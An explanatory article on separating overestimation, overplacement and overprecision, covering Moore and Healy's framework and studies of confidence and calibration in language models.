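# Measuring overestimation, overplacement and overprecision separately in AI systems

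## Three different errors called overconfidence

Overconfidence is confidence that exceeds what the facts support. Psychologists have measured it since at least the 1970s, and scholars have used it to explain wars, strikes, lawsuits, failed businesses and stock market bubbles. People now ask whether AI systems are overconfident too, especially the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. But the word covers three different errors, and a person or an AI system can make one of them without the others.

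A ten-question quiz can show all three errors. A student who believes she got five questions right when she got three has overestimated her score. If she also believes she came first in the class when she finished in the middle, her error is overplacement, which is misjudging how well she did relative to others. Overprecision is being too sure that one's estimates are accurate. If 100 students each give a range that they are 90% sure contains their own score, about 90 of them should have scores inside their ranges. If only 70 do, the students were too sure, even if their best guesses were right on average.

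### One belief distribution, three comparisons

The psychologist Don Moore and the economist Paul Healy defined the three errors separately in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008). They based all three definitions on a belief distribution, which is the set of probabilities that a judge gives to every possible value of a quantity. The quiz has eleven possible scores, from 0 to 10, and their probabilities must add up to 100%. Suppose the student gives 10% to a score of 3, 20% to 4, 40% to 5, 20% to 6 and 10% to 7. Her expected score is the mean of this distribution, which is 5.

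Overestimation compares the mean with the result. Write E(X) for the score she expects and x for the score she got:

Overestimation = E(X) − x = 5 − 3 = 2 points

A negative number would mean underestimation.

Overplacement takes a second belief distribution, for the score of somebody else. This somebody is the reference other, and in Moore and Healy's experiment it was a randomly selected earlier participant. Suppose the student expects a randomly chosen classmate to have scored 4, and the classmate did score 4. She believes that she leads by one point, and in fact she trails by one. With E(Y) and y for the classmate's expected and actual scores:

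Overplacement = (E(X) − E(Y)) − (x − y) = (5 − 4) − (3 − 4) = 2 points

Overplacement is the amount by which a person's believed lead over others exceeds her actual lead. A student who thinks she is two points ahead, and is, has made no error. Krueger and Heck, in *The End of Overconfidence*, a review of a later book by Moore, describe overplacement as a positive difference between a person's assessment of herself and her assessment of others. That definition would count this student as overplacing herself, so they need a further step to separate warranted from unwarranted confidence. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, used yet another quantity for language models. They told models to answer as a random person, an expert or a layman, and compared the overconfidence of these personas with the model's own.

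Changing one number in the example pulls the first two errors apart. If the student had expected her classmate to score 7, the sum would be (5 − 7) − (3 − 4) = −1. She would still overestimate her own score by two points, but she would now underplace herself by one. (People do this regularly on hard tasks.)

Moore and Healy define overprecision as a distribution narrower than reality warrants. The student put 80% of her probability on scores from 4 to 6, and her score of 3 fell outside. That single miss is weak evidence of overprecision, because a well-calibrated 80% range misses one time in five. Detecting overprecision takes many judgments, enough to show that misses occur more often than the stated probabilities allow. An overprecise estimate can be too low as well as too high. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) give the example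 of a student who passed an exam but is convinced that she failed, so she underestimates her result and is far too sure of it. Krueger and Heck call overprecision the least intuitive of the three errors, since people rarely put a 90% range around an estimate in ordinary conversation.

### Calibration, quantiles and credible intervals

A judge is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often its answers are right. For example, 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are correct. Michael and colleagues put questions from six sets to 11 language models from 2024 and 2025. The models' average stated confidence in the answers they favoured was 88%, but 79% of those answers were correct, so the models were not calibrated. A judge can be calibrated without knowing any of the answers. A student who flips a coin on every true-or-false question and reports 50% confidence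 each time is perfectly calibrated.

For quantities such as a length, a cost or a date, probabilities attach to ranges. Someone guessing the length of the Nile might see a 5% chance that it is shorter than 5,000 kilometres and a 95% chance that it is shorter than 8,000. These two values are quantiles of her belief distribution. A quantile is the value below which a stated share of the distribution lies. The range between the two values holds 90% of the distribution, so it is a 90% credible interval, a range said to contain the true value with a stated probability. The 90% is the interval's nominal level. Studies of judgment often call a credible interval a "confidence interval", and forecasters call it a "prediction interval".

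Coverage is the share of such intervals that contain the truth. For a calibrated judge, it equals the nominal level. In the studies that Moore and Healy reviewed, people's 90% intervals contained the right answer less than half the time. Overprecision depends on an interval's width relative to the judge's errors, not on width alone. Somebody who looked up the Nile's length last week may give a range of 50 kilometres and be calibrated, while a guesser who gives a range of 3,000 kilometres may still be overprecise.

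### An uneven literature

Before 2008, researchers studied some of these errors more than others. Moore and Healy searched PsycINFO, a database of psychological literature, for the word "overconfidence" and got 365 hits, 72% of them empirical studies. Roughly 64% of the empirical studies examined overestimation, 31% overprecision and 5% overplacement, or about 170, 80 and 13 papers. The overplacement count is low partly because of the search term. A search for "better-than-average", a more specific term for overplacement, produced another 146 articles. The overestimation count is also uncertain, because most of those studies asked people how sure they were of single answers, a question that cannot distinguish overestimation from overprecision.

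Researchers had routinely assumed that the errors had the same causes, and many had treated overestimation and overplacement as interchangeable. Moore and Healy found that these two move in opposite directions as a task gets harder, and concluded that all three errors are "conceptually and empirically distinct". In 2026, Michael and colleagues, including Moore, asked researchers who study language models to draw the same distinction.

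Each error affects a different decision about using a model. Overestimation matters when users decide whether to let a model act without supervision, because a model that overestimates itself completes fewer tasks than it forecasts. Overplacement matters when they choose between two models based on one model's comparison of itself with the other. Overprecision matters when they decide how far to trust a model's range for a cost or a delivery date.

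### What counts as a model's claim

One can gauge a student's confidence by asking her how she thinks she did, but it is less obvious what counts as a language model's confidence. A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To produce text, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Confidence can enter at several points in this process. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) distinguishes three ways to measure it and illustrates each with the proposition that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*.

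The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it and take the number the model prints, say 75%. This is its stated probability. An evaluator can also ask whether a proposition is true or false and look up the probability the network computes for the token "True". This token probability does not appear in the model's written answer. A third way is to ask 100 times who directed a given film. If 95 of the answers are "David Fincher", the spread of answers suggests confidence of about 95%. If 40 are "David Fincher", 35 are "Sofia Coppola" and 25 are "Quentin Tarantino", it suggests about 40%.

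The three numbers often disagree. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found that six measures drawn from token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in the stated confidence of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares stated confidence, agreement among repeated answers, and probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity), and concludes that they "do not behave like interchangeable readings of one quantity". Agreement was the most informative of these signals but took about ten times as much computation.

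Each number also depends on how the evaluator obtains it. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models express more confidence in an answer presented as their own than in the identical answer presented as a user's, whether or not it is right. Stated confidence is also coarse. On one question set, the six models without extended reasoning that Michael and colleagues tested gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their reports.

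Token probabilities depend on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question sets, keeping each answer fixed and changing only the text before it. The answers had an average probability of 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change alone switched which was better calibrated, stated or token confidence. Michael and colleagues ran into another problem with models that reason in writing before they answer. Once the reasoning contains the words "the answer should be C", the final token "C" is almost certain to follow, so its high probability is poor evidence about whether C is correct.

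The spread of repeated answers depends on a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before an answer is drawn at random. Suppose a model's probabilities for a one-word answer are 60% "yes" and 40% "no". At temperature 1, repeated answers split 60 to 40. At temperature 0.5 the split is about 69 to 31, and near zero almost every answer is "yes". An evaluator can therefore make the answers agree more by lowering the temperature. Keeling and Street suggest temperature 1, with no unlikely tokens cut off, as the least arbitrary choice, but they add that nobody has explained why the spread should reflect the model's confidence even then. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that a leading model's answers to GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, were wrong 48% of the time even where its repeated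 answers agreed strongly.

So "the model is overconfident" is an incomplete statement until it names the source of the number.

### Reports and beliefs

Whether a language model believes anything is a separate question. Keeling and Street distinguish between eliciting a probability from a model and measuring its degree of belief. They think it plausible that models have degrees of belief, but find the evidence inconclusive and doubt that current techniques would track such states if they existed. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein think that attributing a belief requires more than a single verbal report. Their criteria are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) takes up their view.

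An evaluator can measure the three errors without knowing what a model believes, just as one can check a weather bureau's rain forecasts against the rain without asking what the bureau believes. Here, a model's belief distribution is the distribution that it reports or that an evaluator computes from its outputs. The error is the mismatch between that distribution and what happened.

A model's reports would be of little use to somebody about to let it act if they had nothing to do with its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, used simplified medical diagnoses to test whether reports and decisions are related. Models' reported probabilities imperfectly summarized the information their decisions revealed, though the gaps were small for the strongest models.

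In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested models on 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, playing the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For every case they collected 16 responses from each model, including a stated probability, ratings, decisions and bets, and then inferred a single hidden number that would account for the responses. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive power of a hidden number inferred from all the other responses. For weak models it did much worse. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether the hidden number counts as a belief, but their result gives some reason to treat a strong model's stated probability as a guide to what it will do. All their cases concerned yes-or-no events, so the result may not extend to the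 ranges that models give for numbers.

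## Why one confidence number per answer is not enough

In most tests of a language model's confidence, the model answers a question and states the probability that its answer is right, which is its item confidence. After hundreds or thousands of questions, the evaluator compares these probabilities with the share of answers that were right. This method is easy to run and works for any question with a known answer, but it combines overestimation and overprecision into one result and doesn't measure overplacement.

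### Two ways to score item confidence

The simpler score is a subtraction:

Overconfidence = mean confidence − accuracy

Suppose a model answers 20 questions. It states 90% confidence in ten of its answers, seven of which are right, and 60% in the other ten, eight of which are right. Its mean confidence and its accuracy are both 75%, so the difference between them is zero. But the model was overconfident by 20 points on the first ten answers and underconfident by 20 points on the other ten, and the two errors cancelled out.

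Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents this cancellation. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, drops the minus signs and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more. If N is the number of answers and n the number in a given bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (n / N) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

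In the example this is (10/20) × |0.70 − 0.90| + (10/20) × |0.80 − 0.60| = 0.20.

ECE drops the signs, so a model that was 20 points too sure of every answer would also score 0.20, as would one that was 20 points too unsure. Evaluators who care about direction therefore need the subtraction too. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With a single bin from 50% to 100%, the errors in the example would cancel again and the ECE would be zero. Michael and colleagues used ten equal bins, plus an eleventh for answers stated with exactly 100% confidence.

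### Why the two errors coincide on a single item

Neither score can separate overestimation from overprecision, however many questions the evaluator asks. A single answer earns one point or none. If a model gives probability p to being right, its belief distribution for that score has mean p and variance, which measures spread, of p(1 − p), so p determines both. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on questions it gets right 70% of the time. Its expected score is 0.9 when it should be 0.7, which is overestimation. Its variance is 0.09 when it should be 0.21, so the distribution is too narrow, which is overprecision. Changing p to 0.7 corrects both errors.

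A student can be much too sure that she did badly on a ten-question quiz, but she can't be too sure that she got a single two-option question wrong. Moore and Healy illustrate this with a question from a 1977 experiment, which asked whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Participants picked an answer and gave a probability between 50% and 100% that it was right. Anyone sure that "precious stone" was wrong would have picked "liqueur" instead.

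Open-ended questions and questions with more than two options allow probabilities below 50%. A model that states 5% for answers that are right 20% of the time is too sure that they are wrong. But the evaluator still has only one number per answer, and that number determines both the mean and the spread.

This problem affects much of the older evidence, because roughly 74% of the overestimation studies that Moore and Healy reviewed used item confidence. It also affects newer evidence. Discussing their own study of language models, Michael and colleagues write that measures of this kind "perfectly confound overestimation and overprecision". Both papers propose asking for an estimated score over a whole set of questions. Michael and colleagues add that the evaluator should ask how certain the model is of that estimate.

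Asking a model about its total score adds information that its confidence in each answer lacks. Suppose a model states 80% confidence in each of ten answers, which implies an expected score of 8. If the answers are independent, the standard deviation of the total is about 1.3 points. If all ten depend on one passage that the model has either understood or misread, the total is 10 with probability 80% and 0 with probability 20%, so the standard deviation is 4 points. The confidences are the same in both cases, so they cannot show whether the model's beliefs about its total are too narrow.

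### Eleven models and six question sets

Item confidence can show how closely stated probabilities follow accuracy, and Michael and colleagues' study is still useful for that. They registered their analysis plan in advance. The nine-point gap they found between mean confidence and accuracy is an average of very different results. On SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, ten of the 11 models were underconfident, all but the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B. The split was the same on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test.

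The models differed most on logic puzzles from the law school entrance test. GPT-4o stated 86% confidence on average and got 36% right, while GPT-o3 stated 82% and got 97% right. Despite almost the same average confidence, GPT-4o was 50 points overconfident and GPT-o3 was 15 points underconfident. (The puzzles were also the smallest set, with 86 of 230 left after Michael and colleagues kept only questions that every model had answered in usable form.) The overall gap between confidence and accuracy therefore depends on the mix of questions and models as well as on any general tendency of language models, and more easy science questions would have made it smaller.

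Michael and colleagues built a sixth set, LifeEval, to vary difficulty while keeping the type of question the same. They told a model a person's sex and an age the person had reached, and asked it to guess the age at death. The model also gave the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A smaller margin makes the question harder.

The evaluator doesn't need to wait for anyone to die, because the life tables of the US Social Security Administration give the true probability. For a guess of k and a radius of r years:

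True probability = sum of S(i) × q(i) for every age i from k − r to k + r

S(i) is the chance that someone of the stated sex and age lives to age i, and q(i) is the chance that a person who reaches age i dies at that age. Suppose a woman has reached 80, and the guess for her age at death is 81, with a radius of one year. If the chances of dying at 80, 81 and 82 were 6%, 7% and 8%, the true probability that she dies within that range would be 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.07 + 0.94 × 0.93 × 0.08, or about 20%. A model that stated 40% would be overconfident by 20 points on this one question, whereas other tests can establish overconfidence only over many questions.

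At the one-year radius, models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. At the 20-year radius, they stated 80.5%, but the true probability was 92.0%. Confidence changed less than accuracy did, so it was too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, a pattern known as the hard–easy effect.

The LifeEval numbers also show that a gap in item confidence reveals little about the width of a belief distribution. Together, they imply a distribution with far too much probability within a year of the guess and also too much probability more than 20 years away from it, so it isn't simply too narrow or too wide. The models probably had no single distribution behind their four answers and adjusted their stated confidence too little when the radius changed.

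Michael and colleagues compared six ordinary chat models with five models sold as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

| LifeEval result | Reasoning models | Chat models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True probability of the guesses | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Mean stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
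| Rise in overconfidence with difficulty | 0.168 | 0.732 |

The best possible guesses would have had an average true probability of 56.8%, so both groups guessed about as well as anyone could. They differed in the confidence they stated. The last row is a regression slope, which is near 0 if confidence falls as fast as questions get harder and near 1 if confidence does not respond to difficulty at all. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996. Its stated confidence averaged 80% and hardly changed between a one-year radius and a 20-year one. The groups overlap, though, because Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study counts as a chat model, had a slope of 0.192, about the same as the reasoning models.

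Some of the reasoning models may have done well because they remembered the life tables. Michael and colleagues used another model to look for signs of this in the written reasoning, and it found strong evidence in 71.5% of DeepSeek-R1's responses and about half of GPT-o3's. The hard–easy effect and some of the reasoning models' advantage remained when they kept only responses without such evidence. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 showed strong signs of recall in only three responses between them, and their ECEs on the remaining responses were 0.037 and 0.071, compared with 0.084 for GPT-4o, the best chat model.

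### Similar confidence, different accuracy

An earlier experiment used newly generated questions to avoid testing remembered answers. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) combined facts from Wikidata, a public database, into 10,000 reasoning problems with known answers. They tested five models on these problems and gave people ten questions each from a subset of 2,000. Both the models and the people answered yes or no and stated a probability of being right.

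| Respondent | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | 30 |
| GPT-o1 | 73% | 95% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% | 23 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% | 33 |
| People | 66% | 70% | 4 |

Four of the five models had almost the same mean confidence, though their accuracy ranged from 35% to 73%. GPT-3.5 did worse than random guessing. A user who saw only the stated probabilities could not have told the best model from the worst.

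Within each model, confidence carried some information about accuracy. When GPT-4o's stated confidence was ten points lower, its accuracy was about 26 points lower. For people, the same drop in confidence went with a drop in accuracy of only about five points. Sun and colleagues interpret the models' steep slope as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which those who know least overrate themselves most. But a model that ranks its answers fairly well and uses only the top of the scale would produce the same slope. GPT-4o's confidence had a standard deviation of only five points, so small differences near the top of the scale corresponded to large differences in accuracy. We cannot tell from item confidence which explanation is right.

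Seeing a model's stated confidence also made people more overconfident. In a second experiment, participants answered a question, saw a model's answer and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 points. Their overconfidence rose by 4.2 points if they saw only the model's answer, and by 7.6 points if they also saw its stated confidence. Seeing the confidence as well as the answer did not significantly improve their accuracy further.

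### The same answer from somebody else

The argument that overestimation and overprecision coincide on a single item assumes a coherent judge, one that would assign the same probability to "absinthe is a liqueur" and "my answer, liqueur, was right." Language models often assign different probabilities to these two statements.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports an experiment on six open models with MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects. The experimenters placed each of the four options either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's message, and measured the model's confidence in it in three ways. Confidence was higher on average when the answer was in the model's turn, by 15.8 points when they used the probability of the token "True", by 18.1 points when they asked for a percentage, and by 26.8 points when they asked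 for a phrase such as "somewhat high". For GPT-5.2, a proprietary model, the gaps were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. The open models were also more confident in answers placed in their own turn on mathematics problems, questions about common misconceptions and MMLU questions without listed options.

Since exactly one of the four options is right, their probabilities should add up to 100%. For answers in the model's own turn, the totals were between 198% and 315%, depending on how the model was asked. The models thus gave each option an average probability of 50% to 79%, though only one in four was correct. For answers in the user's message, the totals were lower but still too high, at 135% to 243%.

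Michael and colleagues could not have seen such totals because, on multiple-choice questions, they asked for the probabilities of all the options at once, told the model to make them sum to 1, and rescaled them if they did not. If a model assigns 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% to four options, the evaluator's rescaling halves its measured confidence in its top answer, from 80% to 40%, even though the model has not changed.

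One of their six sets, HaluEval, did use the "own answer" format. They showed each model prepared answers, about half of them false, and told it that it had written them. Claude Sonnet 4's stated confidence averaged 96%, but 52% of the answers were correct. The instructions may account for part of that gap, though GPT-o3's stated confidence averaged 54% under the same instructions.

The difference between "own" and "user" confidence is not a good measure of overestimation, because the baseline, confidence in the user's answer, is itself much too high. Neither number describes the spread of a belief. The cause of the difference is also uncertain. The experimenters attribute it to an "ownership bias", but their two prompts also differed in wording, with one asking about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". They also inserted all four options in turn, so many of the "own" answers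 were ones that the model would not have chosen.

The experiment also compared the models with their base versions, which have learned only to predict text. Training them to follow instructions raised ECE by 13.1 points on average, and the chat format added another 2.7. Anyone who has to rely on item confidence can lower the calibration error without retraining by presenting the model's answer as the user's.

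### Wrong guesses without stated confidence

Some widely quoted figures on overconfident AI don't use any stated confidence. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate" based on difficult factual questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The model is told to answer only if it is confident, and that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

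Hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate in late October 2026 at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

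A rate of 50% does not mean that half of a model's answers are false. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. Together with the 50% rate, this implies that it got about 65% of all questions right and 17% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% right and about 5% wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 answered more questions correctly but was also much more likely to guess at the rest.

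The rate measures this readiness to answer. Jackson and colleagues describe their benchmark as a test of "knowledge calibration", but judgment researchers measure calibration by comparing stated probabilities with outcomes, and here the model states no probabilities. The instructions also don't specify how confident a model should be before it answers. One model may answer whenever it gives itself a 30% chance of being right, and another only above 90%. Their hallucination rates would differ greatly even if their beliefs were identical and perfectly calibrated.

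The hallucination rate can rank two models in the opposite order from their overconfidence. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions on a test, would state 60% confidence in each answer, and gets 60 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its hallucination rate is 100% because it answered the other 40 questions wrongly instead of declining them. Another model declines 90 of the questions, would state 100% confidence in its other ten answers, and gets five of them right. It is overconfident by 50 points on the questions it answers, but its hallucination rate is only about 5%, because it gave wrong answers to just 5 of the 95 questions it didn't answer correctly. To compare the two models' confidence, an evaluator would have to ask each for its best answer and a probability on every question, including those it would otherwise decline.

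## How task difficulty pushes the three errors in different directions

On LifeEval, language models were too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones. People make the same errors when they estimate their own scores, but when they compare themselves with others, they rate themselves too high on easy tasks and too low on hard ones. Experienced drivers tend to think they are better than average, while people who try juggling or riding a unicycle routinely rate themselves below the median. In one study that Moore and Healy cite, participants thought they had a 6% chance, on average, of beating a fellow student in a quiz about the native plants of the Amazon, although two equally ignorant students should each have about a 50% chance.

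Moore and Healy explain both patterns with one assumption. People know their own performance imperfectly, and they know other people's performance even less well.

### Deriving the two errors

Consider again a student who takes a ten-question quiz. Beforehand, she knows neither how easy the quiz will be nor how she will do compared with her class. Write S for the average score of everyone who takes the quiz, which measures its ease, and L for the points that her own skill or luck adds to that average or takes away from it. Her score is then

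X = S + L

She is uncertain about both parts. Her beliefs about S follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean mS and variance vS. Her beliefs about L are also normal, with mean 0 and variance vL, so she doesn't expect to do better or worse than anyone else. A classmate's score is the same S plus an L of his own, with the same variance.

After the quiz, the student has a feeling for how it went but hasn't seen her score. The theory treats this feeling as a noisy signal:

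Y = X + E

E is a normally distributed error with mean 0 and variance vE, so the signal is right on average but may be too high or too low on a particular quiz.

Suppose the signal, y, is higher than the score she expected. The quiz may have been easy, she may have done well, or her feeling may be too rosy. Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, divides the surprise y − mS among these explanations in proportion to their variances. If V = vS + vL + vE, a share vS/V goes to the ease of the quiz, vL/V to her own performance and vE/V to error. Her own score includes the first two parts:

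Expected own score = mS + ((vS + vL) / V) × (y − mS)

Her signal carries no information about her classmate's skill or luck, so only the ease of the quiz changes her estimate of his score:

Expected score of another = mS + (vS / V) × (y − mS)

Her prior expectation therefore has a weight of vE/V in her estimate of her own score and a larger weight, (vL + vE)/V, in her estimate of the classmate's score. The formula for one's own score in Moore and Healy's article has the larger weight, but that is the weight for S, and using it would make the two estimates identical.

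As an example, let mS = 5, vS = 4, vL = 2 and vE = 1, so that V = 7. The table compares a quiz on which everyone scores 9 with one on which everyone scores 1. In both cases the signal equals the true score, which is its average value.

| | Everyone scores 9 | Everyone scores 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected own score | 5 + (6/7) × 4 = 8.43 | 5 − (6/7) × 4 = 1.57 |
| Expected score of another | 5 + (4/7) × 4 = 7.29 | 5 − (4/7) × 4 = 2.71 |
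| Overestimation | −0.57 | +0.57 |
| Overplacement | +1.14 | −1.14 |

On the easy quiz, the student underestimates her score by 0.57 points but believes that she leads by 1.14 points when she doesn't lead at all. On the hard quiz, both signs reverse. If everyone scores x, the general formulas are:

Overestimation = −(vE / V) × (x − mS)

Overplacement = (vL / V) × (x − mS)

The two errors have opposite signs whatever the variances are. Both are zero when x equals mS, so "easy" and "hard" here mean easier and harder than expected. A student who had expected a score of 9 would make neither error on the easy quiz.

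The formulas also show that the errors have different sources. If the student learns her exact score, vE falls to zero and she no longer underestimates herself, but her overplacement rises from 1.14 to 1.33 points. To correct that, she needs information about how others performed. Moore and Small (2007) found that placement errors weaken when people receive such information and it is accurate.

Moore and Healy don't claim that people apply Bayes' rule exactly. Their theory predicts the same directions of error as long as people's beliefs end up somewhere between their prior expectation and the evidence, and their beliefs about others move less than their beliefs about themselves. The same reasoning can apply to risks. Smokers overestimate their chance of getting lung cancer, yet believe that they run a lower risk than other smokers. The theory predicts this pattern for a fairly rare event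 if smokers know more about their own habits than about other people's.

### Eighteen quizzes

Moore and Healy tested the theory on 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Each took 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, with an easy, a medium and a hard one on each of six topics. The order was random, except that every block of three quizzes included one at each level of difficulty. Before each quiz, participants estimated the probability that they would get each score from 0 to 10, and did the same for a randomly chosen earlier participant. They repeated both sets of estimates after the quiz, then graded their own answers and gave a final set of probabilities for the other person.

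Asking about one random person rather than the average participant keeps the two belief distributions comparable. An average varies much less than an individual score, so a well-informed judge should have a narrower distribution for it.

Participants were paid for accurate probabilities by a quadratic scoring rule. In dollars, each set of probabilities earned

Payment = 1 + 2p − (sum of the squares of all 11 probabilities)

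where p is the probability given to the score that occurred. Honest reporting maximises the expected payment. A student who gave 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% to the scores from 3 to 7 would earn $1.54 if the score was 5 and $0.94 if it was 3. Certainty about the right score pays $2, and certainty about a wrong one pays nothing.

Such a rule gives people a reason to fail on purpose, because anyone who answers every question wrong can predict a score of zero with certainty. Moore and Healy countered this by also paying participants up to $25 according to their rank on the quiz. Scores of 0 or 1 occurred on only 11 of the 492 easy quizzes.

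The table shows beliefs after the quiz but before grading. The mean expected scores come from Moore and Healy's *Bayesian Overconfidence*, a shorter account of the experiment.

| Quizzes | Actual score | Expected own score | Expected score of another | Overestimation | Overplacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | 8.26 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 6.15 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
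| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 2.95 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

(Overplacement differs slightly from the gap between the two expected scores because it also subtracts the participant's actual lead over the person drawn.)

All four signs on the easy and hard quizzes match the theory's predictions. Before the quizzes, participants expected both themselves and the other person to score 5.36 points, so they did not start out believing they were better. As the theory also predicts, they later used their own results to judge how others had done. With prior expectations and the quiz's average score held constant, each extra point a participant scored went with a 0.31-point increase in the score she expected of the other person.

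Grading affected the errors roughly as the formulas imply. After grading, participants knew their own scores on the hard quizzes, which averaged 0.71, but they still expected the other person to have scored 2.35 on average. The amount by which they believed they trailed grew slightly, from about 1.5 to 1.6 points. On easy quizzes, the amount by which they believed they led hardly changed.

The errors were far larger on hard quizzes than on easy ones. With fixed variances, the theory predicts a difference of only about a third, since the average score was 4.65 points below the prior expectation of 5.36 on hard quizzes and 3.50 points above it on easy ones. Participants' expectations for themselves moved 94% of the way from the prior expectation to the actual average on easy quizzes, but only 83% on hard ones. Their expectations for the other person moved 83% of the way on easy quizzes and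 52% on hard ones. Moore and Healy suggest that people have better information about easy quizzes. For example, someone may be surer that she has correctly named the capital of the United States than the best-selling album of all time. The bottom of the scale probably contributed too, because a participant who scored zero could not underestimate herself, and any doubt would raise her expected score.

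The errors persisted and neither declined steadily over the 18 quizzes, even though participants learned both scores after every round. This fits the theory, since participants could infer little from the results of one quiz about how hard the next would be.

### Opposite correlations in the same data

Quizzes that produced more overestimation tended to produce less overplacement, with a correlation of −.64 across the 18 quizzes. But among people who took the same quiz, the correlation was positive, at .29 on average.

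The positive correlation follows from the definitions, because both errors contain the term E(X) − x. On any one quiz, someone who overrates her own score by two points will also overrate her lead by two points, unless she overrates the other person as well. Across quizzes, beliefs about others change less with difficulty than beliefs about oneself, so people overrate others even more than themselves on hard quizzes and underrate them even more on easy ones. This outweighs the effect of the shared term. An evaluator could therefore conclude from a single test that the two errors rise together, and from a comparison of several tests that they move in opposite directions.

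Another experiment supports only part of the theory. In *Overconfidence in absolute and relative performance*, Grieco and Hogarth (2008) gave 60 people a 20-question quiz with either two or five answer options per question. Those with five options overestimated their scores by 2.40 points on average, and those with two underestimated theirs by 1.85, as the theory predicts.

To measure placement, Grieco and Hogarth gave participants six choices between two gambles. One had a 50% chance of winning, and the other had a chance equal to the participant's percentile in the group, so someone who had outscored 80% of the others would win 80% of the time. People who think they are above the median should prefer the percentile gamble. On average, participants chose it 3.16 times out of six after the hard quiz and 2.63 times after the easy one. Neither figure differed significantly from three, so there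 was no sign of underplacement or overplacement.

The predicted pattern appeared only when participants learned their own scores. The average then fell to 1.72 in the hard group and rose to 3.78 in the easy group. One possible reason is that people who overestimate their scores on a hard quiz don't yet know that it went badly, so they have little reason to think they did worse than others. The gambles were also a cruder measure than a full set of probabilities, because they showed only which side of the median people thought they were on. In a later experiment, Grieco and Hogarth asked people to rank four alternatives, and participants underplaced themselves whether they had overestimated or underestimated their scores. The effect of difficulty on placement thus seems less reliable than its effect on estimation.

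### Overprecision at every level of difficulty

For each belief distribution, Moore and Healy found the range of scores that came closest to holding 90% of the probability. On average, these ranges held 90.5% of the probability and covered 3.11 of the 11 possible scores, but they contained the actual score 73.1% of the time. Unlike the other two errors, overprecision did not change sign with difficulty. Confidence exceeded accuracy on easy, medium and hard quizzes, both for participants' own scores and for other people's.

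Coverage was 55.1% when participants gave their probabilities before the quiz, 85.6% after it and 84.4% after grading. The first figure is low partly because two-thirds of the quizzes were deliberately very easy or very hard, and most scores on them were far from the middle of the scale. But participants saw this happen round after round and could have spread their probabilities more widely. The intervals were also informative, because wider ones went with larger errors (a correlation of .54 for participants' own scores and .23 for the other person's).

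The theory does not explain why people are overprecise. A student who knows the correct variances and applies Bayes' rule is calibrated over all the quizzes she might face. She becomes overprecise only if she misjudges a variance, which the theory does not predict. Moore and Healy acknowledge that it has "little to say" about when to expect overprecision.

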